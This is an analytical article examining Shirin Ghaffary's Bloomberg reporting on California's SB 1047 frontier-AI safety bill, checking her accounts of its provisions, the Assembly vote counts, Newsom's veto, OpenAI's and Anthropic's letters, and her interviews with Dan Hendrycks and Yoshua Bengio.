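# Shirin Ghaffary's reporting on California's SB 1047 and the fights over AI regulation

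## SB 1047 and Ghaffary's reports of its passage and veto

Shirin Ghaffary covers artificial intelligence companies for Bloomberg News in San Francisco. Ghaffary came to Bloomberg from Vox and its technology site Recode. Regulation is not the largest part of the beat. Fortune magazine republishes many Bloomberg stories, and in August 2026, fourteen of the fifteen newest on its *Shirin Ghaffary* page were about companies and the people who run them, including stories on OpenAI's fundraising and its quarrels with Elon Musk, Anthropic's acquisition talks, and Meta's investment in Scale AI. The other reported a vote in the California State Assembly on 28 August 2024.

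Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, to make developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. Both houses of the Legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Votes, bill texts and veto messages are public records in California, so readers can check this part of Ghaffary's reporting on AI regulation more closely than the rest.

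### What the bill required

SB 1047 would have applied to very few companies. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) would also have been covered if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. The June 2024 bill analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), described the targets as models so advanced that nobody yet knew of one.

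The bill used the term "critical harm" for the disasters at issue. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could already find elsewhere.

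The bill required developers to take reasonable care to keep a covered model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law and does not require a guarantee of safety. A court judging a developer's care could consider the quality of its safety protocol, whether its staff had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of rivals building similar models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks.

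Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and tampering, write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

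The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which the press often called a kill switch. A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy or derivative under the developer's control. The requirement did not cover copies running on someone else's computers, which mattered to people who work with open models because anyone may download them. When planning a shutdown, developers had to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure.

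From 1 January 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year to examine its compliance and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Employees could have taken concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner without retaliation, even about a model too small for the bill to cover. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks would have had the same protection.

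The attorney general could enforce the bill by suing for damages, court orders and civil penalties. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that meant up to $10 million, then up to $30 million.

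### From introduction to the Assembly floor

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. According to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), three Assembly committees then approved it, by 8 to 0 in June, 9 to 1 in early July and 11 to 3 on 15 August. The Assembly amended the bill on 19 and 22 August and passed it on 28 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, and the bill reached Newsom on 9 September.

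Three rounds of amendments, one on 3 July and two in August, softened parts of the bill after it left the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in June. The June version, as the committee described it, required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final standard was reasonable care. Legislators dropped a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, and sent the filings it would have received to the attorney general. They also added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning.

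The June version of the bill would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final text dropped the certificate but required yearly audits starting two years sooner.

### The story of 28 August

Ghaffary (2024) reported the Assembly vote the day it happened, in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*. Fortune's syndicated copy of the Bloomberg story is timestamped 8:19 p.m. Eastern, about an hour and a half after the vote. Ghaffary gave the result as 41 to 9 and summarised the bill's duties and the positions of its supporters and opponents. OpenAI, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, were among the opponents. Musk supported the bill, as did Anthropic, more cautiously, after Wiener adopted several amendments the company had suggested.

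The official Assembly count on SB 1047 is 48 to 16, but the count announced on the floor was 41 to 9. Both are correct, for different hours of the same day. Steve Bennett, who presented the bill on Wiener's behalf, told colleagues just before the vote that he expected it to be close. According to the floor transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Floor* (2024), the presiding member, Jim Wood, then called eight times for members to vote before closing the roll, though three calls were usual that day. The 41 ayes he announced were the fewest that can pass a bill in the eighty-seat Assembly.

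Members could still add votes after the announcement. Rule 104 of the Assembly's rules, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, lets a member who missed a vote add it before adjournment that day if nobody objects and the outcome stays the same. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) prints the final roll and, about 95 pages later, the added votes. Bains, Irwin, Low, McCarty, Jim Patterson, Petrie-Norris and Luz Rivas add noes in the entry just before AB 2146, the bill the Assembly took up right after SB 1047. All seven are among the final sixteen opponents of SB 1047, and they account for the rise from nine noes. The ayes also rose by seven.

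This was routine. The vote that same afternoon on AB 1780, a bill against legacy admissions at universities, was announced as 41 to 0 and ended as 62 to 0. Ghaffary's story is timed at 5:19 p.m. and the Assembly adjourned at 10:30 p.m., so she could not have had the final count. She reported the announced figure accurately but did not tell readers that it was provisional.

The late votes enlarged the opposition and made it less Republican. Eight of the nine members who first voted no were Republicans, but six of the seven who joined them were Democrats, in a chamber that Democrats controlled. The margin fell from more than four to one to exactly three to one, and another fifteen members did not vote. No one had spoken against the bill in the debate, where all five speakers, including one Republican, supported it.

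Ghaffary's summary of the bill mostly matches the final text, including the cost thresholds, the phrase "reasonable care", the whistleblower protections and the attorney general's power to sue. "Severe harm", which Ghaffary put in quotation marks, is a paraphrase of the bill's term, "critical harm". "Kill switch" is a fair shorthand for the shutdown requirement if the reader knows that the requirement applied only to models a developer controlled. The story is inconsistent about procedure, saying near the top that the bill would return to the Senate and in the last paragraph that it was already on its way to Newsom's desk.

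A more serious mistake is the statement that the bill "calls for the models to be submitted to third-party testing". Under the California Legislature's final text, the developer designed the tests, ran them and judged the results. The outside auditor checked whether the developer had met its legal duties, including those on testing, but had no duty to test the model. Bennett made the same point on the floor when he said that companies would have to do "their own due diligence".

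Compulsory outside testing would have had someone other than the developer measure how dangerous a model was. In an audit, the developer does the measuring and the auditor checks whether the company followed the required steps. A reader relying on Ghaffary's sentence would therefore have thought SB 1047 more intrusive than it was, when its intrusiveness was the main point in dispute. Her wording doesn't fit the June version either, since that version also called for outside audits of the developer's own risk assessments.

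### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that developers should have to adopt safety protocols. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and he acknowledged that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also said the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, took part in critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it would apply stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules that were based on evidence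 about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and that could keep pace with them.

One of these complaints is that the bill was too narrow, and another is that it was too broad. The text supports the first, because the state agency could revise the operation counts but could not bring in a newly trained model that cost less than $100 million, however dangerous the model was. The complaint about basic functions seems weaker. SB 1047 addressed a model's capacity for critical harm, and a developer could put a model to any lawful use if it posed no unreasonable risk of such harm and the developer had done the testing and paperwork. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, made a similar point about the burden in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, writing that developers mostly had to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

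Newsom also announced that academics, including Fei-Fei Li, would analyse the risks and capabilities of leading models. Li is a prominent AI researcher and the founder of the startup World Labs. Fortune (2024) noted that she had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047.

Wiener responded the same day in a post quoted by Michigan Public (2024). He wrote that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", and that Congress was too paralysed to impose any. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reported that he also called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in the oversight of massive corporations. Newsom had conceded much of this in his veto message, treating federal inaction as a reason for the state to act. They disagreed over whether an imperfect law was better than none while the state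 worked out another. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener.

Ghaffary's only confirmed contribution to Bloomberg's coverage of the veto is a video report on Newsom's decision. Bloomberg Law's *Gavin Newsom Blocks Contentious AI Safety Bill in California* (2024), the second update of the written article, credits Ghaffary with the video, but the article's author remains unconfirmed. What appears to be an earlier and fuller version ran in West Hawaii Today as *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Its paragraphs on reasonable care, the kill switch, whistleblowers and Wiener's defence of the cost thresholds repeat those in Ghaffary's 28 August report almost word for word.

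The overlap is good evidence that Bloomberg reused Ghaffary's copy, but it reveals little about who wrote the new article, because reporters and editors on the same desk routinely share background paragraphs. Unless a byline names the author, the article is best credited to Bloomberg alone.

Reuse of this kind also repeated the August story's weak points. The sentence about third-party testing reappears in West Hawaii Today with only its tense changed. The provisional vote count also persisted, at Bloomberg and elsewhere. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gave the Assembly margin as 41 to 9 a month after the clerk had recorded 48 to 16. A report filed before the Assembly adjourns is reliable on whether a bill passed, because Rule 104 forbids late votes that would change the outcome. But a reader needs the Journal for the margin and the names of those who opposed the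 bill.

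## Company letters and unnamed sources in the SB 1047 fight

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly vote, and Ghaffary reported it the same day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* is a syndicated copy of the story, and NDTV's author page, *Shirin Ghaffary Bloomberg*, lists it under Ghaffary's name alone. Most of the story summarises the letter, which is now public in full. One sentence relies on an unnamed person, who told Bloomberg that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices.

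### OpenAI's letter

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the letter and copied it to the leader of the state Senate, the members of the Assembly and Newsom. Ghaffary wrote that Bloomberg had "obtained" it, a word that often implies a leak. But OpenAI was also giving the letter to reporters itself, and emailed a copy to PYMNTS, which published *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

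OpenAI (2024) argued mainly for federal rather than state regulation. Kwon wrote that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, and that federal bodies such as the Commerce Department and the National Security Council had the expertise to manage them. He argued that states would dilute that expertise if they competed with Washington for scarce specialists. He also wanted federal authorities to settle the balance between open and closed models, because it affects export controls and investment rules. He argued that a single national framework would spare companies a patchwork of state laws and help the United States compete with China.

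Kwon gave less support for his economic argument. He wrote that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, but he gave no figures and named no company that planned to go. Instead, he quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, who had warned Wiener that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from the state. He also cited the opposition of Pelosi and other Californians in Congress.

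In Ghaffary's story, Wiener answered that the law would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were. That deals with the first half of Lofgren's warning, since a company could not have escaped the bill by moving. It could still have withheld a model, but only by giving up the California market. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, Wiener recalled that people in tech had also said everyone would leave if California passed its 2018 privacy law, but they stayed.

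The story conveys Kwon's main arguments fairly but misapplies one quotation. Ghaffary wrote that OpenAI feared the bill could have "broad and significant" implications for American competitiveness and national security. Kwon used those words about the implications of AI itself, which he gave as the reason to regulate it federally. The misapplied quotation makes his point about jurisdiction read as a prediction that the bill would do damage. The summary is still broadly accurate, because Kwon wrote elsewhere that some of the bill's provisions had national security implications.

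Ghaffary also left out the letter's concessions. Kwon wrote that OpenAI supported the bill's goal of safe development and that states could legislate on narrower matters, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. The company's lobbying that session only partly matched this. KQED reported that OpenAI backed AB 3211, a bill on labelling AI-generated content, but listed the company among the opponents who lobbied on AB 2930, a bill against discriminatory AI. AB 2930 originally reached well beyond hiring, so OpenAI could oppose it without contradicting the letter, though a Senate committee had narrowed the bill to employment by the time its author withdrew it.

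Ghaffary mentioned the Future of AI Innovation Act as evidence that Washington was acting. The bill, which OpenAI had endorsed, would have given congressional backing to the new US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI named two more federal bills, one on access to research tools and one on AI education. As Kwon described them, none of the three would have placed a safety duty on developers. He was asking California to defer to federal rules without pointing to any that would serve the same purpose as SB 1047, and he did not say whether OpenAI would accept SB 1047's duties in a federal law.

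### Wiener's reply

The syndicated copy presented OpenAI's case at length but included almost nothing from Wiener, the bill's author, about the letter. It went out before his office had commented, though a representative had pointed Bloomberg to two national security experts who supported the bill. Wiener replied later that day, and Ghaffary shared his reply in a post on X, which CryptoNewz's *OpenAI vs. California* reproduces.

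Wiener's main point was that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but it had not done so and he doubted that it would. He added that, by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law.

Wiener was largely right about Kwon's letter. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's enforcement role and a planned Board of Frontier Models, but he objected only to the state being in charge of them and proposed no amendments. However, Wiener overstated OpenAI's support when he said, according to Silicon Republic, that the company had acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable". Kwon had endorsed only the intent behind some provisions.

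### The paused office talks

Ghaffary cited "a person familiar with the company's real estate plans", who said OpenAI had paused talks about expanding in San Francisco because of concerns about regulatory uncertainty in California. The person asked for anonymity to discuss internal conversations.

This kind of sourcing gives reasonable support to the narrow claim that someone in a position to know told a reporter about a pause, but weaker support to the reason for the pause. A person who follows a company's property plans may know that talks have stopped without knowing why its executives stopped them. Ghaffary does not say whether the person worked for OpenAI or whether the company wanted the claim published, and cites no second source or document for it. The story does make clear that the claim came from one person, and follows it immediately with Wiener's point that the law would apply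 wherever a company had its offices.

The unnamed person's claim helped OpenAI's argument. Kwon's letter predicted that people would leave California but did not mention OpenAI's own offices, and the claim supplied a current example in San Francisco. The Real Deal's *OpenAI subleases 350K sf building in San Francisco's Mission Bay* (2024) reported that the city's office vacancy reached a record 37.3 percent that September. If Kwon had put the claim in his letter, it would have read as a threat, and reporters could have held the company to it. None of this shows that OpenAI planted the story. Ghaffary did not repeat the claim in the report on the Assembly vote a week later.

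OpenAI soon expanded anyway. On 23 September, 33 days after Ghaffary's story, CoStar News' *OpenAI ramps up San Francisco expansion with latest full-building lease* (2024) reported that OpenAI had finalised a lease on a 315,000-square-foot building in Mission Bay. It was the city's largest office deal of the year so far, and the company was touring more space nearby. OpenAI had begun negotiating earlier in 2024, and The Real Deal dated its interest in the building to April.

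The regulatory uncertainty remained, because by then both houses had passed SB 1047 and the veto was still six days away. The unnamed person may still have been right, since both reports would be consistent with a pause of a few weeks or a pause in talks about another building. OpenAI may also have expected Newsom to veto the bill. But the lease makes it hard to believe that the prospect of SB 1047 had much influence on where the company put its staff.

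OpenAI has since kept growing in San Francisco. In *OpenAI surges past 1M sf of offices in SF*, Malone Méndez (2026) reported another sublease of about 280,000 square feet, which brought the company's total in the city to more than 1 million. OpenAI had also just leased 450,000 square feet in Mountain View. Both deals came within about six months of Newsom signing the narrower SB 53, so they are not conclusive evidence of how OpenAI would have responded to SB 1047.

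### Anthropic's letter of the same date

Anthropic, OpenAI's San Francisco rival, wrote to Newsom about SB 1047 on the day that OpenAI wrote to Wiener. In the letter, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. Several weeks earlier, Anthropic had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, objecting in particular to "broad pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to act before a model had caused harm. Amodei now placed the bill about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had requested.

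Unlike Kwon, Amodei went through the bill's provisions. He thought requiring companies to adopt safety protocols and be honest about them would be a major improvement, because nothing then prevented a company from misleading the public about its tests. He also liked tying a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol, which he expected to encourage protocols that worked. But he worried about how state guidance and mandatory audits would interact, and about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. He also thought the whistleblower protections could be abused. He expected the burdens to be manageable if state officials showed restraint.

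Amodei accepted, much as Kwon did, that catastrophic misuse was in theory a national security matter that Washington might handle best. But he thought serious misuse could become possible in as little as one to three years, and he doubted that Congress would act in time. He suggested that California could use guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute in its own rules. This partly answers Kwon's worry about scarce expertise, since a state can follow federal guidance without hiring the people who wrote it.

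Amodei's doubt about Congress has held up well. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) described the industry's push for federal legislation as foundering and reported that OpenAI was now lobbying for safety laws state by state.

Reporters described Anthropic's position in opposite ways. The day after the letter, Silicon Republic listed the company among the bill's opponents. On 28 August, Ghaffary described it as a cautious supporter, which is much more accurate, although Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill.

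### Opponents, supporters and lobbyists

Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reported that more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed SB 1047, and cited a Senate analysis in which opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. A tally like this counts a start-up and a national trade association equally, so it is a better guide to how well the opposition had organised than to public opinion. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that backed the bill, credited venture capital firms with mobilising their networks of AI companies.

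Many opponents criticized the bill's contents in ways that Kwon's letter did not. The Markup reported that Meta feared developers would stop releasing open models if they could be held responsible for what others did with them. According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which work on open software or open models, objected to vague definitions and to computing thresholds that would become outdated. The objection about thresholds has some merit. Other opponents, like OpenAI, preferred federal rules. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called for a national approach and told Assembly members that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill.

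Some of the campaign's claims were wrong. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter with Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The criminal penalty in the earlier bill was for lying to the state, and Wiener removed it in August. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely accused the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz of a similar distortion. The firm had said that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for the defined hazards, but the bill then required only "reasonable assurance". In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) granted that his intentions were good but predicted that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead.

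Besides Musk, the bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*, also named several AI start-ups and Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance research team, told The Markup that he backed the bill partly for its whistleblower protections. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers had written a letter attacking the company's opposition to the bill.

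Ghaffary's reporting on lobbyists is better sourced than the office claim. The 21 August story cited state filings showing that OpenAI and other technology companies had retained lobbyists on the bill. A week later, Ghaffary named OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz as critics with registered lobbyists working on it. Readers can check these registrations, but they show only that a company paid for lobbying, not what its lobbyists told legislators or whether they changed a vote. Ghaffary named no lobbyists on the other side, so readers can't use the list to compare how much each side lobbied.

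KQED reported that OpenAI had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist only that spring. Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers, according to Lovely. That hire mattered more once Newsom had to decide whether to sign the bill.

### What OpenAI had told the senators

Three weeks before writing to Wiener, Kwon had signed another letter about safety to Washington. On 22 July 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024), including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, had sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, twelve questions about the company's safety promises, its treatment of employees who spoke out and its protection against theft of its models.

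Ghaffary reported Kwon's answer on 1 August, in a story that NDTV republished. Kwon wrote that OpenAI would keep its promise to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on safety. He said it would not enforce agreements that barred current and former employees from criticising the company, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. He also pointed to a new safety and security committee. Altman added on X that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next major model.

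The 20 percent promise was smaller than Ghaffary's summary suggests. Kwon's letter referred to a fifth of the computing resources that OpenAI "had secured" by July 2023, to be used over several years. That would be well under a fifth of what OpenAI later had, because it was adding capacity quickly. The senators had reason to ask about the promise, and cited a Fortune report that OpenAI had never fulfilled it. In May, according to NDTV, Ghaffary and Rachel Metz had reported that the Superalignment team had effectively ended. OpenAI had launched that team, which was meant to work on controlling far more capable AI, when it made the promise.

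The story does not include answers to several of the senators' other questions: whether OpenAI could still punish outspoken employees by keeping them from selling their shares, whether staff had raised concerns about its cybersecurity, and whether it would publish assessments of models already in use.

Kwon's two letters do not contradict each other, since a company can promise to test its models and protect its critics while opposing a state law that would compel it to do so. But SB 1047 would have made the consequences of breaking that promise very different, because it would have let California's attorney general take a developer to court. The senators could ask questions, as two more Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, did a week after Kwon's answer. The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024) reported that the two saw a discrepancy between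 OpenAI's public comments and accounts of how it treated whistleblowers.

Ghaffary covered both letters but did not mention the first when reporting the second. Wiener came closer to connecting them in his reply, which Ghaffary posted on X, where he described SB 1047 as asking large AI labs "to do what they've already committed to doing". Kwon had cited the same kind of voluntary commitment in his letter to Wiener as evidence that federal efforts were already under way.

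## Interviews with Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio

Ghaffary also published question-and-answer interviews in Bloomberg with two supporters of SB 1047. The first, in late June 2024, was with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. The nonprofit's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, which in California means it helped Wiener draft and promote it. The second, in late August, was with Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Hinton and Yann LeCun.

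The interviews do not appear to be freely available in full, unlike Ghaffary's August news reports, which other outlets republished. Both men argued for regulation elsewhere in the same period, but those statements can't show what Ghaffary asked or how they answered.

### Hendrycks's case for the bill

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's lobbying arm, includes in its list of press coverage a piece dated 27 June 2024 and headlined "An Up-and-Coming AI Safety Thinker on Why You Should Still Be Worried". The list doesn't include the outlet, but the date and description fit Ghaffary's interview. If it is the same piece, the headline suggests the interview was as much about the dangers of AI in general as about the bill.

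Three weeks earlier, Hendrycks had spoken to Semafor about the politics behind SB 1047. *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) reported that the bill's backers worried about a second Trump presidency. In 2023, President Biden had signed an executive order that required companies building powerful AI models to audit the models' safety and share test results with the government, but any later president could cancel it. Hendrycks called AI risk a bipartisan issue, but said that if Trump took a strong stance against AI safety, it might make sense not to ally with him.

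He also based his case for legislation on promises the companies had already made. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he said that making AI companies keep their voluntary commitments was one reasonable priority for policymakers. Wiener used much the same argument against OpenAI in August. It is a modest case for a law, since a company that means to keep its promises loses little when they become binding. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks the promises were vague, because a court would then have to decide what they meant.

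Hendrycks campaigned for the bill. He testified for it before the Assembly's Judiciary Committee on 2 July, and TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* page lists an opinion piece, "In Support of California's AI Bill", dated 27 August, the day before the Assembly vote.

He also had ties that opponents thought relevant. He was a safety adviser to xAI, Musk's AI company, and Fortune (2024) reported in July that his nonprofit received funding from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker associated with effective altruism. Many people in that movement regard AI as a threat to human survival, and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, had mocked the movement's role in supporting the bill. The xAI position doesn't look like much of a financial motive, since Hendrycks later said it paid him $1 a year. In the same remarks, which Fortune (2024) published that November, he said a new role advising Scale AI paid $12.

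### The Gray Swan charge

Another of Hendrycks's ties became public only after the interview. Gray Swan, a start-up he had co-founded, had operated without publicity until 16 July. Its *Systems online* (2024) announced two products: Shade, a tool that repeatedly tested a company's AI systems for weaknesses, and Cygnet, a language model based on Meta's Llama 3 that Gray Swan had trained to resist attempts to make it misbehave.

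Three days later, the technology publication Pirate Wires (2024) accused Hendrycks of a possible conflict of interest. Brandon Gorrell, who wrote the article, argued that Hendrycks's organisation had in effect written a bill that would make AI developers buy safety services, while Hendrycks owned part of Gray Swan, a company that could sell them. He added that Gray Swan might end up setting the standards regulators used to judge whether models were safe, and that it had already won a British government contract worth about £129,000.

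Hendrycks replied on X that the bill's audits, like those of the accounting firm PwC, would check whether a company had done what it said it did, not whether its testing was good enough. He said Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits and that he was not involved in any such efforts. Gorrell found this "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". He noted that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as co-founder and chief strategy adviser, while Hendrycks had called himself only an "advisor" in his reply. He also argued that an auditor would need test data, which a tool like Shade could supply.

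Hendrycks was right about the audits, since the bill's auditors had no duty to test models themselves. But that doesn't answer Gorrell's point about data, because developers would have had to test their models before release, and Shade was a testing tool. The charge is weaker, though, because the market would have been small. SB 1047 would have required very few companies to do any testing. Gray Swan stood to gain more if the bill led to wider regulation, or led smaller companies to decide that they should test too.

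The claim that Hendrycks's side wrote the bill "in all but name" goes beyond the evidence. It relies mainly on a podcast in which Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said Wiener had asked the co-sponsors to help flesh out his proposal. Calvin also said that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Gorrell's article now carries two corrections. One withdrew a statement that the proposed state agency would choose the outside auditors, which had suggested that a friendly regulator could steer work to Gray Swan. The other clarified that Wiener first approached the Center, which then set up the Action Fund, and that Wiener asked the fund to co-sponsor after that.

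On 25 July, six days after the article, Gray Swan (2024) said that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake, to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company also said it took no position on SB 1047 and would not become a compliance auditor. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, valued the stake at about $20 million. That figure is a rough estimate, since Gray Swan was a private company that had launched the week before.

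Giving up the stake ended Hendrycks's own financial interest in Gray Swan, but it did not completely separate Gray Swan from the Center for AI Safety. Gray Swan had described its leadership as including two founders of the Center, presumably Hendrycks and one other, and the July statement covered only Hendrycks's shares.

Ghaffary's interview almost certainly did not raise the charge, because nobody had made it yet. The interview came out nearly three weeks before Gray Swan's public announcement, when Hendrycks knew about the company and Ghaffary probably did not. Readers therefore could not weigh his financial interest in AI safety testing while he was helping to promote a bill that would have required it. The omission is little evidence of how careful an interviewer Ghaffary is, but it shows how much an interview depends on what the interviewee chooses to disclose.

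### Bengio's exchange with Fei-Fei Li

By the time Ghaffary's second interview appeared, Bengio had already defended the bill in print against Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher who later advised Newsom. He was then chairing an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, with 75 contributing experts. He had also discussed AI risk and the role of policymakers with TIME in mid-July.

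In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Fortune, 6 August), Li (2024) argued that SB 1047 would hurt those already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. She had three main objections. The bill would hold a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse, although no developer can predict every use. Its shutdown requirement would scare programmers away from open models, for fear that the software they built on might be deleted. It would also hurt universities, whose students and researchers depend on open models that they could not afford to train.

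Li also called the $100 million threshold arbitrary. She acknowledged that academic models fell below it at the time, but warned that the bill would cover them if public investment in university research grew as she hoped. She complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. She was not against regulation, and offered to work with Wiener on a better law.

Bengio (2024) replied in Fortune nine days later with *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He called the bill a bare minimum and said its cost threshold would spare start-ups and smaller companies. Makers of medicines, aircraft and food have to meet safety rules, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently. He also argued that a legal duty would stop careless companies from gaining an advantage over careful ones. Like Li, he would have preferred federal rules, but he thought state action was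 indispensable because Congress was gridlocked.

Bengio's argument about the shutdown requirement was stronger than Li's. He pointed out that the requirement applied only to models under the developer's control, a limit meant to let open-source developers comply. Legislators did not amend the bill between the two articles, so Li was writing about the same text. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same correction in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) listed the limit among the changes that reflected open-source developers' concerns, along with the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

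Li's worry about liability was harder to dismiss, because a company that releases a model openly can't supervise what others do with it. Semafor had reported in June that responsibility for modified versions was the most contentious part of the bill. The AI researcher Andrew Ng raised a related objection in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, arguing that the bill's definition of a hazardous capability might make the builders of large models liable for what their users did.

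Bengio acknowledged this problem, writing that for open models much more advanced than today's, complying would take more than a clause banning illegal activity in the terms of service. He saw this as a reason for the law, because nobody can recall a model once it is public. He argued that society should act before far more capable open models were released, and he wanted a democratic process to weigh their risks against their benefits. Li put more weight on what researchers and small companies would lose if fewer models came out. They disagreed mainly about how to weigh these concerns, so a closer reading of the shutdown clause would not have settled the dispute.

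Bengio illustrated his point that a release can't be undone with an open model that people were using to generate child pornography. SB 1047 would not have prevented that case, which was not a critical harm as the bill defined it. He also wrote that society could not let companies "grade their own homework", just after saying that the bill relied on developers to assess their own risks. The outside audits and the threat of a lawsuit make these two statements easier to reconcile, though developers would still have assessed their own risks.

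He did not answer Li on universities or on bias and deepfakes. Marcus did respond on universities, noting that most of the requirements applied only to very expensive models. That addresses the fear that universities would have to comply, but not that they would lose access to other people's models. Li was right that SB 1047 left out bias and deepfakes, but other California bills dealt with them that session, so the omission was a weak reason to reject this one.

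Both authors had connections relevant to how their articles should be read. A note under Bengio's article disclosed that Wiener's office had helped to arrange it. Fortune's introduction to Li did not mention that she had founded an AI start-up. Lovely pointed out in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning against the bill, had invested in her start-up. Neither connection makes an argument wrong, but Li's article had political influence. According to Lovely, Pelosi and other members of Congress cited it in opposing SB 1047, also without mentioning the investment.

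### The balance of Ghaffary's interviews

Both of Ghaffary's known interviews on the bill were with supporters. No interview with an opponent from those months is known, though Li and Ng were both publicly arguing against the bill and either would have been an obvious choice.

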